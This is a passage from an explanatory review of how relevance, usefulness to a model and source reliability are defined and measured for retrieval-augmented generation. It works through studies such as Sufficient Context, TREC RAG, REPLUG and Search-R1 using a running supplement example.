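One fix is to call a passage relevant if it would change the probability of some answer for a reader who had already seen certain other passages in the collection. This returns to Cooper's idea of judging a sentence by what it contributes in combination with others. It also means that determining relevance takes a great deal of computation, because the collection of 2.77 million passages described earlier contains about 3.8 trillion pairs.

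In *Some steps towards a general theory of relevance*, Cohen (1994) defines something as relevant to a question if it is a reason, though not necessarily a conclusive one, for accepting or rejecting an answer. Cohen rejects the classical probabilistic definition as a general account of relevance. Probabilities can still make something a reason, but relevance no longer means a change in probability. Cohen's definition covers P3 and P6 well, but P5 fits only loosely because it is a reason to ignore someone else's reason.

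A reader who has seen only P2 and settles on 0.50 has calculated correctly but is missing evidence. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, discusses two inferences about how long a man called Jones will live, each using only part of what is known about his age. The usual objection is that they ignore the total evidence, which puts Jones between 55 and 60. Suppes points out that if Jones were a personal acquaintance, it might be impossible to set out everything we know about him. A model with five retrieved passages can't use the total evidence either, so its conclusion depends on which part of the evidence the ranking selects.

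### Three ways to test for an answer

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a real collection, so researchers use simpler tests, most of which look for answers. The simplest checks whether the right answer appears word for word in the retrieved text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared this check with human judgments of whether the retrieved text was enough to answer the question. On 115 difficult examples, the two agreed 80.9 per cent of the time. The check missed 24 per cent of the texts that people judged sufficient, and people judged 13 per cent of the texts it accepted insufficient.

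Exact matching fails on small differences, such as "13 August 1896" and "August 13, 1896". It is useless for the supplement question, because the right answer is "no", which appears on many pages. It also requires knowing the right answer in advance. Researchers can supply answers for a test, but a search system in use has only the question and the passages. A ranker trained on such labels may therefore learn mostly what an answer looks like, and P2 looks as much like an answer as P3 does.

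Longer answers need a finer measure of relevance. TREC has had a track for retrieval-augmented generation since 2024, and *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) is one team's paper from this year's round. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 round was scored. Participants received 105 requests, each two or three sentences long, and their systems wrote answers of up to 400 words. The organisers split each request into smaller questions. Assessors gave a passage 1 if it was merely related to the request, 2 if it answered one of the smaller questions, 3 if it answered two or three, and 4 if it answered four or more.

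Language models then extracted "nuggets" from the passages graded 1 or higher. A nugget is a short piece of information that an answer might include, and the models marked each one as either vital or "okay", meaning helpful but not essential. For part of the evaluation, human assessors edited the nuggets. The main score for an answer was

strict vital recall = (vital nuggets the answer fully conveys) / (all vital nuggets)

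In the organisers' example, an answer about sport and society fully conveyed one of three vital nuggets and partly conveyed the other two, so it would score 1/3 on those three.

This is a good measure of how much an answer covers, but it doesn't check whether the nuggets are true. One passage that received a 2 was an essay that ended with an advertisement for an essay-writing service. For the supplement, the models could extract "S lowers blood pressure" from P2 and the opposite from P3, and mark both as vital. P5 would get a good grade only if someone had thought beforehand to include, among the smaller questions, one about whether the trials were sound.

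Nuggets written by language models have another weakness, according to *Insider Knowledge* (2026). A capable system can produce much the same nuggets itself and include them in its answer. The paper identifies only one public test of retrieval-augmented generation whose nuggets people wrote without help from a language model.

Joren and colleagues proposed a test that can be applied without knowing the right answer. All the text the model receives, taken together, is "sufficient context" if it makes some answer of the right kind plausible, such as a place when the question is where someone was born. Two of the researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), give an example in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. The question is which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is on topic but insufficient,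 while a passage that places room 404 at CERN, the physics laboratory, is sufficient.

The test doesn't use the right answer, so a false answer can pass. P1, P2 and P4, the top three passages by topic, are sufficient context for the answer "yes". If the system adds P3, the context becomes insufficient, because contradictory passages fail the test unless they contain enough information to resolve the contradiction. Adding P5 might make the context sufficient again by giving a reason to disregard P2 and P4. So a system that searches until it has sufficient context could stop after P1, P2 and P4 and never find the evidence against them.

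### What models do when the answer is missing

Joren and colleagues wanted to know whether models make mistakes because they lack necessary information or because they misuse the information they have. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether context was sufficient, and its verdicts matched human ones in 93 per cent of 115 examples. They then applied it to three larger sets of questions. It judged the context sufficient for 77.4 per cent of the questions in FreshQA, which asks about changing facts, and for about 44 per cent of those in HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which often require several steps of reasoning.

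On the 115 examples, where people had judged sufficiency, five models gave these results:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Declined to answer, insufficient context | Correct, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
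| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

All five models gave more wrong answers when the context was insufficient, but the difference was tiny for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Only 52 of the examples had insufficient context, so one answer changes a model's result on those examples by about two percentage points. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at declining to answer.

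On the larger sets, the best models answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. The researchers think stored knowledge explains most of this, though a model can also guess on a yes-or-no question. Sometimes the passages supplied part of what a model needed. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The model could read in the passages that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but it had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

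Retrieved text also made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 per cent of questions without it and 52 per cent with it. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2 per cent of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1 per cent wrongly with insufficient context. That comparison probably overstates the effect, because the 10.2 per cent is a share of all questions and the 66.1 per cent is a share of only those with insufficient context, which may be harder.

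Teaching a model to decline to answer proved difficult. The researchers trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 examples, changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient context. After training, the model declined 2.2 per cent of the time on MuSiQue, down from 11.8 per cent. They had more success when they left the model unchanged and used a separate program to decide when to withhold its answer, based on the sufficiency verdict and the model's stated confidence. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10 per cent.

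Google has since used the sufficiency test to decide when to search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that checks what information is missing before it answers. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the system searches again for "rashes" or "adverse events". The system answered 90.1 per cent of 824 difficult questions correctly even when it had to choose the right collection from four. But every question had a known answer, so this evaluation doesn't show when the system would stop searching without an answer.

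### Questions without a simple answer

The case for ranking answer-bearing passages first depends on four premises:

1. The question has an answer.
2. Some passage in the collection states it.
3. The fact that a passage states an answer is a sign that the answer is true.
4. A passage that states no answer has little to offer.

Simple answer labels, which mark a passage as relevant if it contains the answer, are reasonable for a question such as "When was CERN founded?" Many pages give the date, most of them correctly, and a page about CERN without the date is not much help. Test sets contain many questions like this, which may be why these labels have worked well for researchers.

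But some questions, such as "Why does supplement S lower blood pressure?", have no true answer because they assume something false. P2 may well offer an explanation, while P3 only reports that the effect doesn't exist, so a ranker built to find explanations will choose P2. The question about room 404 seems to have the same fault, since Robert Cailliau, who worked on the early web at CERN, has called the story a myth. If so, the model example of sufficient context supports a false answer. Joren and colleagues left FreshQA's false-premise questions out of their study, so their error rates don't cover this problem.

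Cooper's approach suggests a remedy. For a yes-or-no question, it treats evidence for "no" as equal to evidence for "yes", and a system could treat the assumptions behind other questions the same way. It would check whether the supplement works before looking for a reason why, and P3 would then be an answer-bearing passage.

Contested questions have several competing answers. If the results of good trials conflict on whether a supplement helps people over 70, the best response is to describe the conflict. A review that describes the evidence as inconclusive is then the most accurate passage available, but a ranker that favors definite answers will place a page that simply says yes or no above it.

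Some questions have no known answer. Suppose no one has tested whether supplement S prevents strokes. The right response is "not known", but the only pages that answer the question may be sellers' pages. If the system accepts "not known" as an answer, a passage stating that no trial has measured strokes counts as containing the answer. Often there is no such passage, and the system has to decide what to conclude from a search that found nothing.

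That depends on how good the search was. Let p be the probability, before searching, that the collection contains an answer, and r the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a failed search, the probability that an answer is there anyway is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

The six search agents described earlier found between 52 and 79 per cent of the documents containing an answer. If r takes those values and p is 0.5, the chance that the search has missed an answer is between 17 and 32 per cent. An agent that finds no answer can say so, but it shouldn't say that none exists. The same problem arises with the doctor's question about allergies. If the patient had no reactions, the records may not mention any, and the system's conclusion would depend on how thoroughly it had searched.

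### What a stated answer is worth

A question can have an answer that no single passage states. The compound K example needs two passages, and many questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining facts from several places. An agent can search for these facts one at a time if it can work out which ones it needs.

The link between stating an answer and its being true is weaker than it seems. A statement is evidence for an answer only if the source would be more likely to make it when the answer is true:

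P(source states the answer | it is true) > P(source states the answer | it is false)

A seller who would say that the supplement works whatever the trials found is equally likely to say so whether or not it works, so the seller's word adds no evidence. All of P2's weight as evidence came from its trial, so P2 has none after the retraction.

Models don't always distinguish between a passage that contains an answer and one that is evidence for it. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo science questions together with passages that stated the right answer but reached it by guesswork or vague memory. Its accuracy rose from 67.0 per cent without a passage to 85.4 per cent, about the same as the 84.1 per cent with proper evidence. GPT-4o's accuracy on trivia questions also rose, from 94 per cent to 99. The models evidently adopted the stated answers despite the poor reasons given for them. This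 improved their scores because every stated answer in that part of the experiment was correct, whereas the answers stated in the supplement passages are not all correct.

P5 and P6 contradict the last premise, that a passage without an answer has little to offer. This premise is also the hardest to replace, because an assessor can see whether a passage states an answer but can't so easily see everything it might be evidence for. *Patrick Wilson* (White, 2019) describes two library indexes that Wilson imagined. One lists writings by subject, and the other lists them by what they would help someone to study. A person studying how children form concepts might get no help from writings on that subject and a great deal from writings on chimpanzees. Wilson didn't think librarians could build the second index, since they would have to start from particular questions and ask what each book might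 contribute.

A reranker does start from a particular question, so it can check this for every passage it receives. But it can't identify P5 as useful unless it also has P2, and it receives P5 only if the first ranking keeps it. White argues that citation indexes already do part of what Wilson wanted, because they record which writings people have used and for what. Such an index could connect P5 to P2 through the trial that both refer to. Once a system had found an answer in P2, it could look up everything that cites the trial and check those few documents for reasons to doubt the answer.

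## Usefulness to the reader and usefulness to the model

Nobody can list everything a passage might be evidence for. A more direct test is to give the passage to whoever has to answer the question and see whether they do better. By this test, P5, the retraction notice, is relevant if readers who see it answer correctly more often than readers who don't, whatever its subject and whether or not it states an answer.

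Calvin Mooers, who coined the term "information retrieval", defined it in 1951 as turning a person's need into a list of documents "containing information useful to him" (quoted by Saracevic in *Why is relevance still the basic notion in information science?*). Researchers then spent decades looking for a way to measure usefulness to a person. Now that language models read the results, many researchers measure usefulness to the model instead. This is easier, but it can favour different passages from those a person would find useful.

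### What a document is worth to a person

Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Relevance* that Cooper's 1971 paper, which defined relevance by logical entailment, treated usefulness as a separate matter. In *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness* (1973), Cooper argued that the user's estimate of what the results were worth would be a nearly ideal measure of a search system. *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness part II* (1973) expresses this estimate in a unit such as the number of dollars users would have given up to use the system.

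Suppose someone is about to start buying a twelve-dollar bottle of supplement S every month. If P3, the regulator's review, changes their mind, it saves them 144 dollars in the first year. The same page may be worth nothing to someone who had already decided against the supplement, although its topic and answer are unchanged.

Cooper accepted that the full method was impractical and outlined compromises. Another objection is that people can be pleased with results that harm them. A reader who wants the supplement to work might value P2, the seller's blog, more than any other passage. Soergel, in *Is User Satisfaction a Hobgoblin?*, replied to Cooper that usefulness should mean helping the user perform a task better. On this view, recall is unimportant or even harmful in many searches, but vital in others. A shopper needs one good review of the trials, while the regulator writing that review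 needs every trial.

Patrick Wilson's situational relevance, also from 1973, depends on the questions a person cares about and what that person already knows. P5 is situationally relevant to a shopper who has read P2 and believes it, but not to one who has never come across the trial. Wilson meant the situation as the person sees it, so a document can be irrelevant to someone who has misjudged what they need to know.

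Saracevic's 2007 review sorts these ideas into five kinds of relevance. The examples in the last column are new.

| Kind of relevance | What the document has to fit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The query, as the search algorithm scores it | P1, the encyclopedia article, which scored highest |
| Topical | The subject of the query | Every passage except P5 |
| Cognitive | What the reader knows and wants to know | P3, but not P4 if the reader has already read P2 |
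| Situational | The reader's task or decision | P3, for someone about to buy the supplement |
| Affective | The reader's goals and feelings | P2, for someone hoping that the supplement works |

The last three kinds require knowledge of the reader, which a search system usually doesn't have.

### Why search engines relied on clicks

A search engine can't directly measure how useful each result is to its users, but it can record what they do. According to Zhang and colleagues in *Beyond Relevance*, search engines came to infer usefulness from clicks, time spent on a page and behavior across a whole session. Recommendation systems also use purchases.

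Unlike relevance judgments, these records cost almost nothing to collect. They also come from people with real needs, whereas an assessor often has to guess what the searcher wanted.

People decide whether to click before they have read the page, so a click shows that the title and extract looked promising. A long visit may mean that the page was useful, or that it was hard to follow. P2 might do well on all these measures, since a persuasive sales page gets clicks, long visits and purchases. P3 might do badly because it is clear. If the extract already says that the supplement doesn't work, the reader has no need to click.

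When a model reads the results, the user may never see the list, so there are no clicks on it. The user can rate the final answer, but the rating doesn't show which passage helped. However, researchers can have the model answer a question, then answer again with a passage added, and repeat this for every passage in the collection without the model remembering earlier attempts. They can't do this with a person, who may still remember P3 when answering with the next passage.

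### Accuracy with and without a passage

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turn this comparison into a definition. The usefulness of passage d to model L for question q is

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, no passage))

Here L(q, d) is the model's answer with the passage, L(q, no passage) is its answer without one, and Acc is accuracy. A passage is useful to the model if u is above zero. This definition is close to Soergel's proposal, with the model in place of the person.

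The researchers ran each model once per passage and marked an answer right if it contained the expected words, so u could only be −1, 0 or 1. Repeated runs would give fractions. Suppose a model answers the supplement question many times and is right in half of the runs with no passage. With one passage at a time, it gets these results:

| Passage | Accuracy with it | Usefulness | Rank by usefulness | Rank by topic |
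|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3, regulator's review | 0.95 | +0.45 | 1 | 4 |
| P6, table of raw results | 0.80 | +0.30 | 2 | 5 |
| P5, retraction notice | 0.55 | +0.05 | 3 | 6 |
| P1, encyclopedia article | 0.45 | −0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| P4, copy of the blog | 0.25 | −0.25 | 5 | 3 |
| P2, seller's blog | 0.20 | −0.30 | 6 | 2 |

The three passages ranked highest by usefulness are ranked lowest by topic, and a careful reader would have picked the same three. Usefulness to a model can still differ from usefulness to a person. A model that can analyse the table of results in P6 benefits from it, but most shoppers couldn't interpret the page, and a weaker model might get nothing from it either.

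The range of possible scores depends on how much the model already knows. If its accuracy without a passage is a, then

−a ≤ u ≤ 1 − a

In the example a is 0.50, so no passage can score above +0.50. For a model that is always right unaided, a is 1 and no passage can score above zero. P3 would score zero, as would an unrelated passage that left the model's answer unchanged. A search system built to maximise u would have no basis for ranking P3 above the unrelated passage, although a person checking the answer would want P3.

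As models learn more, then, retrieved passages can help them less and harm them more. Retrieval already does harm on some medical questions. In *HYPER*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four models on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions. When they used the question itself as the search query, retrieval made all four models less accurate on both sets, with average accuracy falling from 71.0 to 69.1 per cent on one and from 78.6 to 77.5 per cent on the other. In earlier tests that they cite, retrieval made five of six models, including GPT-4, less accurate on the harder set, but helped all six on questions based on the research literature.

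Most of the retrieved text was on topic but didn't help the model choose between answers. For a question about which disease causes severe anaemia at birth, a passage linking a disease to severe anaemia doesn't help unless it also includes when the symptoms start. Chang and colleagues had the model draft an answer, then search for support for it, for facts that would distinguish it from the alternatives, and for the meaning of clues in the question. With these searches, average accuracy rose to 75.0 and 81.1 per cent, so retrieval could help once the queries targeted evidence for choosing between the answers.

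### Three ways to train for usefulness

Computing u for every passage in a large collection would take far too many runs of the model. Researchers instead use the model's answers to training questions to train a search system, which can then rank new passages with little computation. Subtracting the model's accuracy without a passage doesn't change the order of passages for a given question, so many of these methods skip the subtraction.

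One method uses the probability that a model gives to the correct text, which is a finer signal than whether its answer is right. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, had a retriever fetch twenty passages per query. They converted its similarity scores, s, into shares that add up to 1, and did the same with the probabilities that a language model gave to the correct text after reading each passage:

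retriever's share for d = exp(s(d)/0.1) / (sum of the same quantity over all fetched passages)

target share for d = exp(P(correct text | d)/0.1) / (sum of the same quantity over all fetched passages)

Training adjusts the retriever until its shares come closer to the target shares. The language model stays as it is.

In the supplement example, the retriever's starting shares, based on the topic scores, are 36 per cent for P1, 29 for P2, 24 for P4, 11 for P3, about 1 for P6 and almost nothing for P5. If the accuracies in the table above are also the probabilities the model gives to "no", the target shares are 80 per cent for P3, 18 for P6, 1.5 for P5 and less than 1 for the other three together. Training would therefore move P3 to the top. A passage the retriever doesn't fetch gets no target share, so in a large collection P5 might never enter the calculation.

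After this training, the retriever improved the text predictions of eight language models by 7.7 per cent on average, compared with 4.7 per cent for the untrained retriever. The gain was smaller on a set of exam questions, where OpenAI's Codex scored 68.3 per cent without retrieval, 71.4 with the untrained retriever and 71.8 with the trained one.

The second method grades answers instead of probabilities. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the model one retrieved passage at a time and use the score of each answer as the passage's relevance label. They proposed this method, eRAG, for evaluating search systems. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also describes uRAG, which trains one retriever on how well several models perform with its results.

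Salemi and Zamani compared labels by how closely the search scores based on them tracked the model's accuracy when it received fifty passages together. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google, the best rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.53 for eRAG labels, 0.36 for labels based on whether a passage contained the answer, 0.22 for human labels and 0.06 for another model's relevance judgments. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human labels, because people had marked whole documents and the researchers counted every passage in a marked document as relevant. The answering model also had only 60 million parameters.

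*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the model that searches, and leaves the search engine and its ranking unchanged. The model writes queries, reads the results and searches again until it answers. An attempt earns 1 if its final answer exactly matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. In one version, the model attempts each question several times, and the training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. The training ignores the retrieved text so that the model doesn't learn to write such text itself. Across seven sets of questions, Search-R1 improved on methods such as ordinary retrieval by an average of 41 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 20 per cent for one with 3 billion.

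A reward for the final answer contains little information about the searches. Suppose five attempts at the supplement question all end in "yes". They all earn 0, even if one of them found the trial number and was a single search away from the retraction notice. Several projects in 2026 have therefore added rewards for the steps in between:

- *SIGHT* (2026) gives a smaller reward when the evidence that the model extracted contains the right answer, even if the model then answers wrongly.
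- *OASES* (2026) tests the model's ability to answer after each search and rewards the search for any improvement, which applies the idea behind u to one search at a time.
- *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) rewards actions that depend on the retrieved evidence.

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 14,000 training questions from linked facts in Wikipedia and recorded which passages supported each step. One question required an agent to find the dynasty of the father of the monarch who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. The agent's search identified the monarch and the dynasty of a man named Narathu, but not that Narathu was the monarch's father, so the agent earned two thirds of the credit for evidence.

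Giving this credit to the queries that found the evidence raised the average F1 score on seven test sets from 51.25 to 54.34. F1 measures the overlap between the words of the given and expected answers. The trained agent found more of the supporting evidence but was about equally good at using it. The extra reward depends on a record of which passages are evidence for which facts, and doesn't measure usefulness to the model. In this experiment, then, judgments of evidence improved a system that researchers had already been training on right answers.

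### Passages chosen for one model

Zhang and colleagues used their definition to find out how much a model could gain from passages chosen specifically for it. They tested Llama 3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on six sets of factual questions. Three of the sets allowed a comparison with passages that people had chosen. For each question, the researchers pooled the top 20 search results with the human-chosen passages and kept those that turned a model's wrong answer into a right one. These are the results on Natural Questions:

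| What the model received | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 36.24% | 24.71% | 30.38% | 34.54% |
| Top 20 search results | 58.12% | 58.41% | 60.73% | 64.08% |
| Human-chosen passages | 70.46% | 67.32% | 71.55% | 73.60% |
| Passages chosen for that model | 80.30% | 78.60% | 80.68% | 82.16% |

The last row is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each passage by checking the model's answer against the right one, which a system in use can't do. They had twenty passages to try, so some may also have qualified by luck. If each of twenty worthless passages had a 5 per cent chance of leading the model to the right answer, and the chances were independent, at least one would do so 64 per cent of the time. Luck is a bigger concern for yes-or-no questions than for Natural Questions, where a model is unlikely to produce the right name or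 date by chance. The researchers read the chosen passages that people had not marked and found that most did help to answer the question.

Methods that choose passages without using the right answer recover little of the possible gain. The researchers had each model draft an answer, read the 20 search results and pick out the useful ones. On Natural Questions, Llama then scored 59.0 per cent, only about one point more than with all 20 results. It scored 76.2 per cent when passages were chosen from the same 20 results using the right answers.

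On the three datasets with human-chosen passages, each model did best with passages chosen for it, next best with the human-chosen ones, and worst with those chosen for another model. The definition of usefulness probably explains part of the gap between the last two. If a model can already answer a question, no passage can improve its accuracy, so its set of useful passages for that question is empty. That empty set can't help a second model that doesn't know the answer. People, by contrast, marked passages that contain the answer, regardless of what any model knew.

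The results for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fit this explanation. Unaided, Llama answered 75.5 per cent of the questions correctly and Qwen3-8B answered 59.2 per cent. Qwen3-8B scored 73.7 per cent with the passages chosen for Llama, compared with 87.6 per cent with the plain search results and 94.7 per cent with the passages chosen for Qwen3-8B itself. Llama lost less from the swap, scoring 90.0 per cent with the passages chosen for Qwen3-8B.

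Zhang and colleagues also point to differences in what models can understand. The human-chosen passages that helped a model tended to be more predictable to that model. But much of what makes a passage useful seems to be the same for all models. Weaker models often did better with passages picked by a stronger model than with passages they had picked themselves. The retriever that Shi and colleagues trained with a single version of GPT-3 improved the predictions of all eight models they tested. A company that changes models every few months would lose little by training its search system for general usefulness, at least until someone finds a practical way to get close to the results in the last row of the table.

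### Where the right answers come from

All of these measures need something to count as the right answer. Trivia questions have an answer key, but many questions people ask an assistant don't, and for some nobody knows the answer.

A mistake in the key can also turn the ranking upside down. Suppose the key for the supplement question dates from before the retraction and has "yes" as the right answer. If the model always answers yes or no, its measured accuracy with each passage becomes 1 minus the old figure, so

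new u = (1 − Acc with the passage) − (1 − Acc without it) = −u

P2 becomes the most useful passage, at +0.30, and P3 the least useful, at −0.45. Training would then teach the search system to prefer the seller's blog to the regulator's review, and its test scores would rise as it learned this.

Shi and colleagues needed no answer key because they trained on ordinary text. They took 800,000 passages, used the first half of each as the query and treated the second half as the correct text. This provides plenty of training data, but it rewards retrieving passages that help predict what a document says next, whether or not those passages are true. If the document were a sales page for supplement S, the most useful passage could be another sales page. The researchers did exclude the source documents from the collection the retriever searched, so it could not return the same page.

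Another substitute is an answer drafted by a model. Zhang and colleagues ranked passages by how probable each one made the draft answer. On TriviaQA, where the drafts were usually right, this worked better than asking the model to rank the passages. On Natural Questions, it worked better for Llama but worse for all three Qwen3 models. In the supplement example, a draft based on the top three results by topic would probably be "yes", and the method would then rank P2 higher because it supports that answer.

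### Right answers from weak evidence

Even with a perfect answer key, a right answer doesn't show that the passage was good evidence. In the example, the model answers correctly in 45 per cent of its runs with P1, which contains no answer. If researchers labelled P1 from a single run, they would have a 45 per cent chance of marking it as a passage that leads to the right answer. A rival seller's page that said "S doesn't work" without giving a reason could be as useful to the model as P3. If the model believes both pages, scores based on accuracy can't distinguish them.

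Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had all passed an automatic correctness check. They found that 112 of them (43.8 per cent) lacked adequate support. In 23 cases the main claim had no valid citation, in four it had only one supporting source, and in 85 the cited sources were not independent of one another. Another 32 answers ignored a conflict between sources. The standard is strict, since an answer that cited only P3 would fail for having a single source. But repeated copies of one source were by far the most common fault, and rewarding right answers does nothing to discourage them.

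A model trained this way might also search, ignore what it finds and answer from memory. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-G1* that a reward for the final answer gives equal credit to an answer drawn from evidence and one recalled after a pointless search. They tested for this by replacing the key fact in the retrieved text with a false one. Models trained by the Search-R1 method kept their original answer only about 5 per cent of the time, so they were using what they retrieved. However, both models tested were small and could answer at most about a fifth of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset unaided, and a model that knows more has more opportunity to rely on memory.

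The test measures only whether a model relies on its evidence, regardless of whether that evidence is reliable. This is a drawback, because relying on a false passage counts as a success, and a model that passes the test perfectly will also rely on P2.

Search-G1 adds a bonus to the reward for right answers that follow a search. The bonus grows with

(estimated chance that deleting the evidence would change the answer) × (estimated chance that the model can't answer without searching)

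The reward also goes down if the model searches more than once. On Natural Questions, the smaller model's accuracy was 45.3 per cent with this reward, compared with 35.2 per cent with the Search-R1 method. It also made about two searches per question instead of three. In a sample of right answers that followed a search, human reviewers judged that the evidence supported 84 per cent.

### Scoring passages one at a time

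The definition of u also assumes that a passage's usefulness doesn't depend on which other passages the model sees. P5 scores only +0.05 because a model that sees it alone has no reason to connect a trial number with supplement S, but it could be much more useful beside P2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat single passages as a first step. Salemi and Zamani found that eRAG's scores tracked the model's accuracy less closely as the number of passages grew, which they attribute to the model combining information from all of them.

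Search-R1 avoids the problem because its reward depends on everything the agent found. If the agent reads P2, searches for the trial number, finds P5 and answers "no", the whole sequence is rewarded. But any useless searches along the way are rewarded too, and an agent can't learn to search for the trial number unless it first does so by chance.

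## Source reliability as part of relevance or apart from it

P2, the seller's blog, is on the subject and states a definite answer, but it comes from a company that earns money if readers believe the supplement works. Ranking passages by usefulness to the model puts P2 at the bottom only when someone already knows the right answer. A search system without the answer may still have information about the source, and could rank passages from reliable sources higher. It would need an estimate of which sources are reliable and a way to weigh reliability against topic.

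### Reliability, credibility, popularity and authority

A source is reliable if its assertions track the truth on the matter in question, and credible if it seems believable to a reader. A polished sales page can be credible without being reliable, while P6, the table of raw trial results, may be reliable but not credible to most shoppers.

Popularity is also different from reliability. PageRank, the measure Google's search engine was built on, scores a page by the links that point to it. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) compared PageRank with its own estimates of how often websites state correct facts, and found almost no relation between the two in 2,000 randomly chosen sites. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent of the web by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy.

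Patrick Wilson added a fourth idea, "cognitive authority", in *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983). People learn most things from others, so they have to decide whom to believe. A source has cognitive authority for someone if it influences their thinking and they would consciously accept that influence as proper. This authority comes in degrees and covers only some subjects, so a reader might defer to a cardiologist about blood pressure but not about tax. Wilson noted that a person can be an expert without anyone else realising it, but can have cognitive authority only for people who recognise them as an authority.

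Credibility and cognitive authority therefore describe how readers regard a source, while reliability describes how accurate it is. A search system needs reliable sources, but most of the available signs, such as a famous name or a professional layout, indicate credibility or cognitive authority instead.

The academics and students in Wang and Soergel's study considered quality when they chose documents, but readers of AI answers may be less careful. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people trusted an answer significantly more when it had citations, even if they had not checked the sources closely. If users don't judge the sources, the search system's assessment of them matters more.

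### What a source's word is worth

Probability gives a way to measure how much a source's statement should count. Suppose a reader has no idea whether supplement S works and starts at 0.5. This calculation leaves the trials aside and considers only the verdict of each source. The seller says that the supplement works with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.8 if it doesn't. After hearing the seller say yes, the reader should believe

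P(S works | seller says yes) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

The seller's yes hardly changes the reader's belief that the supplement works, because the seller would probably say yes either way. The regulator says no with probability 0.1 if the supplement works and 0.9 if it doesn't, so a no from the regulator lowers the reader's probability that it works from 0.5 to 0.1.

To combine the two, the reader multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio for each statement, which is its probability if the supplement works divided by its probability if it doesn't:

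odds = 1 × (0.9/0.8) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.125, a probability of 0.11

The seller's disagreement raises the reader's probability only from 0.10 to 0.11. It would take 19 sellers independently saying yes to cancel out the regulator's no. P4 doesn't count as a second seller because it is a copy of P2.

The same assumptions show what each source's opposite verdict would be worth:

| Statement | Probability that S works, starting at 0.5 |
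|---|---|
| Seller says yes | 0.53 |
| Seller says no | 0.33 |
| Regulator says yes | 0.90 |
| Regulator says no | 0.10 |

A seller who admitted that a supplement didn't work would be worth listening to, since sellers rarely say so. Most systems give each source a single reliability score, which can't show that the seller's admission is stronger evidence than the sales pitch. The seller is right 90 per cent of the time if the supplement works and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't, an average of 55 per cent. A system that used only this average would put the probability that the supplement works at 0.55 after a yes and 0.45 after a no, giving too much weight to the sales pitch and too little to the admission.

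### One dimension of relevance or a separate test

Evidential relevance already accounts for reliability, because a statement that a source would make regardless of the truth has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so is irrelevant. On this view, the source needs no separate test. The reasons people give for choosing documents also suggest that reliability is one of several dimensions of relevance.

The case for testing reliability separately is more practical. An assessor can use what they learn about a source's record for many questions, but needs a new judgment of topic for each one. A merged score also hides information that the model needs. A low score could mean that a passage is reliable but off topic, so the model should ignore it, or on topic but unreliable, so the model might mention the claim with a warning.

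The order of the two tests also matters. If a system takes the top three passages by topic (P1, P2 and P4) and then removes the unreliable ones, only the encyclopedia article is left. The system has to test reliability while the list is still long enough to contain P3.

Reliability can't replace topical relevance, either. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of choosing four sources for each question. The first took the four most reliable sources, and the second took the four most reliable among those with relevant information. With ten sources to choose from, accuracy was 66.3 per cent for the first method and 72.7 per cent for the second. With 1,000 sources, it was 68.9 and 76.8 per cent.

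The first position better explains why a passage is evidence, and it explains why reliability depends on the question. P2 is a poor source on whether the supplement works but an excellent one on what its seller claims. The second position is more useful for building a system. The system should score relevance and reliability separately, combine the scores to rank passages, and pass both scores to the model.

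### Scoring sources by type

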